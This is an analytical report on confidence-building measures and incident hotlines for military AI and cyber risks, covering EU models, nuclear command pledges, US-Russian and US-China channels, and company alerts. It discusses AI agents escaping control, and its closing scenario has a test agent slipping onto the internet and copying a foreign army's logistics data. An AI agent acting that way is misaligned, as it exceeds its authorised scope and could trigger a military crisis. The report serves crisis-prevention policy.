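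Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, uses civilian law as a model for avoiding arguments about definitions. The EU's AI Act sorts AI uses into four levels of risk. It prohibits the riskiest, such as social scoring, sets strict conditions for high-risk uses, requires labels for some others and leaves the rest to voluntary codes. Governments could sort military uses in the same way, starting with those that nearly everybody considers too dangerous. Romansky also suggests an international body that would first offer expertise and might later audit systems.

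The risk levels in the EU's AI Act seem easier to copy than the process that produced them. EU members share courts and a parliament, unlike the United States and China. Yet even EU members left purely military AI out of the Act, and they disagree about autonomous weapons. Austria wants a ban, while France stresses the value of military AI for strategic autonomy.

### Announcing exercises and inviting observers

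Cold War measures relied on counting soldiers. Under the Vienna Document, a state must announce an exercise with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers if there are at least 13,000. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, but several Western governments suspected the real number was much higher.

AI exercises have no equally obvious number to declare. Fifty people in one building could test a thousand AI agents against a simulated power grid. A better rule might require states to give notice of any test that another state could detect and misread, such as drones flying near its border or software scanning its networks. The rule would exclude simulations on closed networks, which alarm nobody unless they leak onto the internet, as some did in 2026.

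States find observers harder to accept than announcements. Miotto notes that friendly countries may let each other watch cyber exercises, but rivals are unlikely to, because doing so would reveal their capabilities. Demonstrations of hardware are more promising. The Vienna Document already requires a member that introduces a new type of major weapon to show it to the others. An army could drive an AI-guided armoured vehicle around a course without revealing its software. Visitors would see what the vehicle could do, though a later software update could change that.

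CNAS also proposes rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between the American and Soviet navies. A new agreement could bar autonomous ships and aircraft from firing first. If everyone followed this rule and all sensors worked, two drones that met over a disputed reef would not start a battle. Other governments could check compliance by watching how the drones behaved, without inspecting their code.

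The rule would fail if a drone mistook a flare for a shot. States may also break such rules when obeying them is dangerous. Before the First World War, a warship was expected to stop a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. Submarines that surfaced to do this risked being rammed or fired on, so their commanders increasingly sank ships without warning.

Horowitz and Scharre consider two further measures. Vehicles could carry lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are, but an army might send false signals, and many systems switch between modes. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones and airline routes. This is most needed at contested borders, but a government may fear that keeping its drones away would weaken its claim to the territory.

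### Human control of nuclear weapons

Some governments have already ruled out letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

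The American promise of 2022 is broader than the 2024 statement with China. Under the 2024 statement, AI could analyse warning signals, rank possible responses and draft the order, provided that a person made the final choice. The 2022 promise also covers the information that reaches the president, but it doesn't specify how closely a person has to check it.

A pledge of human control could also rule out systems that might reduce the pressure to launch nuclear weapons early. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. A government that trusts such a system can wait when a warning is ambiguous, because it expects retaliation to follow even if its leaders are killed. CNAS accepts that this argument has some logic, but a malfunction in an automatic system could also start a nuclear war.

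Horowitz and Scharre think that cheating on a human-control pledge would do the other side relatively little harm, since most states would sign only if they already did what the pledge required. States could therefore easily accept the pledge without inspections, but signing it may change nothing. The pledge would matter more if it bound a future government that was tempted to automate.

### A pledge to stay out of nuclear command networks

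In 2014, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested a promise not to break into nuclear command networks. This would demand more, because it would restrict what intelligence agencies and armed forces may do to others. Wehsener and colleagues propose a related norm against poisoning safety-critical data.

The pledge might read: "No party will enter, alter or disrupt the computer systems of another party's nuclear command, control and communications, or the AI models and data on which they depend." Negotiators would then have to decide whether it covers only systems used exclusively for nuclear forces or also shared systems and their suppliers.

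| Act | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a program in the network that carries launch orders | Banned | Banned |
| Poisoning a contractor's training data for nuclear warning software | Unclear | Banned |
| Breaking into a satellite ground station that also serves conventional forces | Allowed | Banned |
| Photographing missile silos from space | Allowed | Allowed |

The narrow version leaves out early-warning satellites, where a misread intrusion could be especially dangerous. The broad version covers them but also protects some of the enemy's conventional forces, which a state at war would want to attack. Listing the protected networks would make either version clearer but would also show an enemy where to look. States would therefore probably settle for general categories and argue about individual cases.

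AI agents create another difficulty, because an agent sent to read a defence contractor's emails could accidentally enter the nuclear part of the network. The pledge could require the agent's operators to exclude known nuclear systems and to withdraw as soon as they recognise one. Although few intelligence agencies would want to, they would also have to tell the victim, who might otherwise find the traces later and assume the intrusion into its nuclear systems was deliberate.

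A breach of the promise would become known only if the victim found it. If the network's owner has a 10 percent chance each year of finding a hidden program, the program has a 59 percent chance of going undetected for five years (0.9^5). A few years without a discovery are therefore weak evidence that everybody is keeping the promise. A victim that finds an intrusion still has to identify who was responsible, and might stay silent to avoid admitting that its nuclear network was vulnerable.

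The pledge would also make any intrusion a state discovers stronger evidence of a planned attack. In an invented example, a state finds ten intrusions over 20 years, nine for spying and one to prepare an attack, so each has a 10 percent chance of being attack preparation. If the pledge stops eight of the spying operations but not the planned attack, the state finds only two intrusions, and the chance rises to 50 percent. The state has far fewer incidents to misread but more reason for alarm at each one. This would be dangerous if a third party or a stray AI agent caused one of them during a crisis.

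Intelligence agencies have reasons to resist an agreement not to hack nuclear networks. Access to a rival's network might reveal preparations for a strike, or show that a frightening alert was only a drill. Some military planners also hope to use hacking to stop missiles before launch, and the United States reportedly tried to sabotage North Korean missile tests with cyberattacks in the 2010s. The country with the best hackers would give up the most under such an agreement, and it could not be sure that others were complying.

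Under the pledge, the agencies could still use human agents, satellites and radio interception. One such agent, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, helped Western leaders understand in 1983 that Moscow genuinely feared a nuclear first strike. Giving up access to the enemy's network might even make a country safer, because such access made players overconfident in the war game by Schneider and colleagues.

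A weaker pledge could allow spying and ban only sabotage. Agencies would find it easier to accept, but a victim that found a hidden program would still have to guess whether it was meant for spying or sabotage.

The full pledge seems worth making even without verification, mainly because it would help the governments that signed it restrain themselves. Before signing, a president would have to ask which operations their own government is already running in the other side's nuclear networks, and might learn of some for the first time. Afterwards, an official who objects to a new operation could cite the pledge. It would not restrain a government whose leaders intend to cheat.

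### Do these measures change behaviour?

The best evidence, which comes from conventional forces, is mixed. India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 to limit the use of firearms near their disputed border. In June 2020 their soldiers still fought there with clubs and stones, and at least 24 died. CNAS thinks the agreements probably reduced the number of deaths, which is plausible because the soldiers had firearms available and both armies generally did not use them.

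Horowitz and Scharre write that the Incidents at Sea Agreement is perceived to have reduced the risk of accidental escalation. Still, in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute about navigation rights. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot. Nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the agreements.

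Measures that rely on written reports have a weaker record. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to declare their laboratories and defence research every year. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 UNIDIR study by Puscas, described these reports as scant and inconsistent. Some governments lack trained staff, but unwillingness to report is the larger problem. A false report can also reassure people who should be worried. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchange of reports in 1987 while secretly running its biological weapons programme.

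Most evidence about cyber measures concerns whether governments carry them out. Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, maps this for six organisations, including the OSCE and the UN. It is much harder to tell whether a shared strategy paper has ever prevented a conflict, because a crisis that did not happen leaves little evidence. In 2021, CNAS was pessimistic about cyber measures, arguing that the major powers lacked clearly shared interests in cyberspace.

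Critics can reasonably call many of these measures symbolic. A promise that a state can make without giving anything up reveals little about that state. For example, an analyst may think a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. If the analyst expects 90 percent of peaceful states and 80 percent of aggressive ones to sign a declaration, a signature raises the chance that the rival is peaceful from 50 to only 53 percent. If 70 percent of peaceful states but only 20 percent of aggressive ones would admit observers, an invitation raises it from 50 to 78 percent.

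Governments seem to prefer the cheaper measures. At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, delegates from all regions scored proposals from 1 to 4 for how acceptable they were and how much good they would do:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish lessons on testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
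| Agree on principles for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates expected the most from principles for high-risk uses but found them harder to accept than a national strategy. The differences are small, and Puscas treats the scores only as an illustration of what these delegates thought. Military talks may be the best compromise, since they scored well on both expected benefit and acceptability and don't require anyone to accept a limit. The low score for a new expert group partly reflects the workload of small delegations.

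Some countries also worry that voluntary measures will replace binding law. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement have argued in the talks on autonomous weapons that such measures should complement a treaty. Others, including Russia, present them as useful in themselves. A government that opposes a treaty can use a declaration to look cooperative, but blocking the declaration would not make a treaty more likely.

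Defenders of CBMs reply that even a promise that is easy to make can influence the officials who carry it out. CNAS points out that staff who want more testing can cite a public commitment when a commander is in a hurry. CBMs also help diplomats learn each other's concerns before a crisis. Diplomats can start without an agreed definition of AI, just as they agreed on measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. Marijan accepts that CBMs cannot solve deliberate deception or deep political distrust.

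The most modest argument for transparency measures is that other states learn something when a state breaks its commitments. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia why it was massing troops near the border. Russia let the 48-hour deadline pass without answering and invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure could not stop an attack that Moscow had decided on, but Russia's silence gave other governments one more reason to take the build-up seriously.

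## How could states communicate during an AI or cyber incident?

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could easily have thought that the United States was joining the war against Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain where the aircraft were going and why. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, acknowledged the message and passed it on to Cairo.

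Johnson knew that the aircraft were his, but in a cyber incident, a company or a criminal gang may have started the program, and a government may have to answer for it without ever having heard of it.

### What a channel has to settle

The two sides first have to agree on what triggers a message. An agency that reported each of 2,000 foreign intrusions a year would send five or six messages a day, and the officials receiving them would soon stop reading carefully. If it reported only physical damage, it wouldn't mention a hidden program in an air-defence network until it was too late. A workable rule might require messages about intrusions into a few sensitive kinds of network, and about any AI agent that has entered a foreign system and that its operator can't stop.

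A good channel also has to be staffed at all hours, since 5 p.m. on a Friday in Washington in winter is 6 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. It needs both a technician who can compare server records and someone who can speak for the government, such as a presidential adviser, because one person may not be able to do both. They should also have a list of the agencies and companies to call.

The first message can briefly state when the incident began, which internet addresses are involved, what the program is doing, what the sender wants, and when the sender will write again. Text is safer than speech because both sides can translate it carefully and keep a record. The Washington-Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, used teleprinters rather than telephones.

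AI can now imitate an official's voice, and a forged message could be worse than no message. Governments can exchange cryptographic keys in person beforehand and use them to sign every message. A valid signature shows which office sent a message, but not whether the message is true. The communication line should also be separate from the networks an intruder is likely to reach. It needs regular tests too, and operators of the 1963 hotline exchanged test messages every hour.

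Finally, the parties need rules for responding to a message, such as how soon the recipient must acknowledge it, whether the recipient must preserve its records, and what happens if it does neither. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that contact points, incident classes and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun adds that the two sides don't need to trust each other first, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

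### The US-Russian links of 2013

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three communication links for ICT incidents. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical data on malware. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had exchanged arms control notifications since 1988, would also handle formal enquiries about cyber incidents that worried either government. In a crisis, a secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

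This design was sensible because it separated technical questions from political ones and relied mostly on existing equipment and staff. But a working group that was supposed to hold regular talks about threats stopped meeting after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

The best-known use of the links came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. NBC News reported that the Obama administration used the link between the nuclear centres to warn Russia against interfering in the vote. The United States had already publicly accused Russia of the hacking, so the message was more a threat than an enquiry. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in 2019 that the two sides had exchanged messages on the subject until January 2017, and that the United States had refused to let Russia publish them.

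It is hard to tell whether the warning worked. American officials found no sign that hackers had changed any votes, but Russia may never have planned to. WikiLeaks kept publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen from the Clinton campaign. The links gave both governments a private way to argue about an intrusion while their relations were very bad, but did not lead them to agree on the facts.

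### The UN Points of Contact Directory

Most countries have no hotline to each other, but the UN's Global Points of Contact Directory, which opened in May 2024, gives them at least someone to write to. Each participating state can nominate a diplomatic contact and a technical one. Joining is voluntary, and a state that receives a request doesn't have to help.

More than 110 of the UN's 193 members had nominated contacts for the directory by early 2025. If 110 had done so, both states would have a contact in only about a third of all pairs (110 × 109 ÷ (193 × 192) = 32 percent). The directory is therefore most likely to fail when one country has a small or poorly funded cyber agency, and the other country also has the fewest other ways to reach it in that case.

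The UN's disarmament office sends test messages, called ping tests, every six months to check whether the contacts still respond. These can show that an official has changed jobs, but not whether a contact could get an answer from a defence ministry at night. Simulation exercises test more of the process. UN members have also supported an optional template for requests that includes a description of the incident, the help wanted, an acknowledgement and a rough timetable for the answer.

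The Directory now belongs to the Global Mechanism, whose plenary discussed it on 23 July 2026, according to UNIDIR. States could use it for incidents that involve AI without changing its rules. But its contacts work for governments, and company employees may well be the first to know about a runaway AI agent.

### The US-China agreements of 2026

China and the United States discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed a more regular dialogue but did not formally set one up. On 20 September, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency reported only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press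 story. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

Bessent sounded more certain the next day, when he told CNBC that the United States and China had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line", according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the risks under discussion included AI agents that escape control.

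Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their summit in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word except in two places. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" each time. The American text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026".

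"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. The difference in wording doesn't matter if both governments mean the same thing, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an ordinary hacking agent is not superintelligent, and a Chinese official could argue that the channel covers every chatbot failure. A short list of example incidents would prevent this dispute better than either term.

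At the summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's statement in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The statement gave few details.

Preparations continued in October and November. 华尔街见闻 republished an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. According to the article, the two countries still had to decide which incidents to report through the channel, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. They also needed a common definition of a "major risk". A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been too short in September to settle specific issues.

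The two militaries' Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group held its fourth meeting on 2 and 3 November in Washington. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said the two sides had discussed how to strengthen communication and avoid miscalculation, but the spokesperson did not mention the memorandum.

A week later, Bessent said the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes'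 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Later that day, they and Putin issued a declaration that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported.

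### Does the US-China channel exist yet?

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that a first AI dialogue had taken place as part of that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is less clear whether the November round took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that was not the detailed exchange Yuyuan Tantian described. On 24 November, the caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

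By early December, neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly confirmed a separate November round of talks, a working incident channel or a signed military memorandum. Any of these could exist without an announcement, especially the memorandum, but ordinary companies and junior officials could hardly use a channel they didn't know about. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could discuss the details.

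The table compares what the public record shows about the three arrangements.

| Question | US-Russian links, 2013 | UN Directory, 2024 | US-China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | Incidents that raise national security concerns | Each state decides | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
| Who answers? | Technical teams, nuclear centres or senior officials | Diplomatic and technical contacts | Not public |
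| What does it contain? | Malware data, formal enquiries or a conversation | Up to the sender, with an optional template | Not public |
| How does the receiver know the sender? | Mostly by the dedicated government line | By the list of contacts | Not public |
| What must follow? | No public duty to explain the incident | No duty to help | Not public |

The channel benefits from having grown out of trade talks, because Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and have easy access to their presidents. But a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China. Beijing has suspended talks for political reasons before. In August 2022 it cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

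China also doesn't want the bilateral dialogue to replace wider talks. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed further exchanges with Washington but called for the UN to remain the main channel for AI governance. If a stray American or Chinese AI agent attacked a hospital in a third country, that country would have no access to the bilateral line.

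### Alerts from companies

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considers the US-China mechanism easily achievable but points out that it leaves out the private sector. This omission is serious because companies own most of the leading models and were responsible for the test intrusions of 2026.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron promoted, partly fills the gap. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

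A company can often identify its own agent faster than a government can, because it has the agent's records and can compare them with a victim's list of addresses and times. But it may hesitate to send an alert that could lead to a lawsuit or a criminal investigation. It may also not know that its agent has reached a military network, since a supplier's computers are rarely labeled as part of one. Without a deadline, a company could report an intrusion a month later, when a crisis would probably be over, and still keep its promise under the Paris Call.

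### An AI agent in a military logistics network

Suppose a company in Country A tests whether its AI agent can break into a practice network, and a configuration mistake lets the agent reach the internet. It enters the network of a spare-parts supplier in Country B, then the logistics network of B's army, which stores records of fuel stocks and truck schedules. The armies of A and B are in a standoff over an island. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, B's technicians find the agent copying the schedules, which would show an enemy where B's troops are about to move.

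B has to choose a channel first. If it had the arrangements that China and the United States are planning, it could use the AI channel, which economic officials negotiated, or the military one. The economic officials can reach AI companies more easily, and the military officials can reach the commanders near the island. B should probably send the same text through both, but the two offices in A then have to coordinate their answers so that one doesn't apologise while the other denies everything.

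At 10:30 B writes that a program has entered a government network and is contacting three addresses in A. It asks A to find out who is responsible and stop the program, and promises another message at 4 p.m. A's duty officer acknowledges the message within half an hour. Neither side has explained the incident yet, but officials in B who want to wait before retaliating can now give their colleagues a reason to do so, and A has a reason to keep its ships away from the island that afternoon.

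The officer in A then asks the army and the intelligence services, which all say that the program isn't theirs. If the officer replies "not ours" at noon and the company recognises its agent at 3 p.m., B will think the first answer was a lie. A more accurate reply would be "No government agency has claimed it, and we are asking companies." B could help by sending a fingerprint of the program's file. But an AI agent may write new code for each target, in which case nobody else would have a matching file, and the addresses and times would be more useful.

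How much B should trust A's account depends partly on when A gives it. Suppose B thinks an accident and a spying operation are equally likely. If A would claim an accident after 90 percent of real accidents, but also after 60 percent of the spying operations that B discovers, the claim should raise B's estimate of the chance that this was an accident from 50 to only 60 percent. If the company had instead noticed its mistake on Monday night, A could have warned B before B found anything. A might give such a warning in 60 percent of accidents but in perhaps 3 percent of spying operations, because it would expose its own undiscovered spies. An early warning would then raise B's estimate to 95 percent. These figures are invented, and a clever spy agency could sacrifice a minor operation to make a later lie more believable. Still, A should probably put more effort into getting companies to report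 quickly than into composing a good explanation afterwards.

A learns from B's message that somebody got into a government network, and roughly how long B took to notice. If B names the server or describes how it found the agent, A's army also learns something about B's defences. B can leave out these details at first, but A's company may then need longer to find the right records.

Replying can be just as awkward for A. To remove the agent completely, B needs to know which vulnerability it used. A's intelligence service may be using the same vulnerability to spy on B, and might press the government to send a vague answer or none. Even a vague answer would make B search its network more thoroughly and perhaps discover the spying. A state that wants its incident channel to work has to decide beforehand who can overrule the intelligence service.

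A hostile government could also buy time by answering politely, asking for more details and promising a reply at 4 p.m. while its program kept copying files. B should therefore disconnect the infected computers immediately, whatever A promises. If the logistics network can't run without them, the choice is harder, because disconnecting them may stop B's trucks during the standoff. B could use paper records for the most urgent fuel deliveries that afternoon, as armies did before they had such networks.

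Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have failed before. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what the United States called an accident, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The lines worked technically, but Chinese leaders chose not to talk, perhaps because a quick answer would have looked weak or because they had not yet agreed on what to say.

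If B's message went unanswered at 4 p.m., its officers might take A's silence for guilt. Earlier test messages would help them judge. If A's desk had answered 19 of the last 20 tests within an hour, its silence would be a good reason to worry. If it had answered only 10, then most likely nobody was at the desk, and B could try the embassy.
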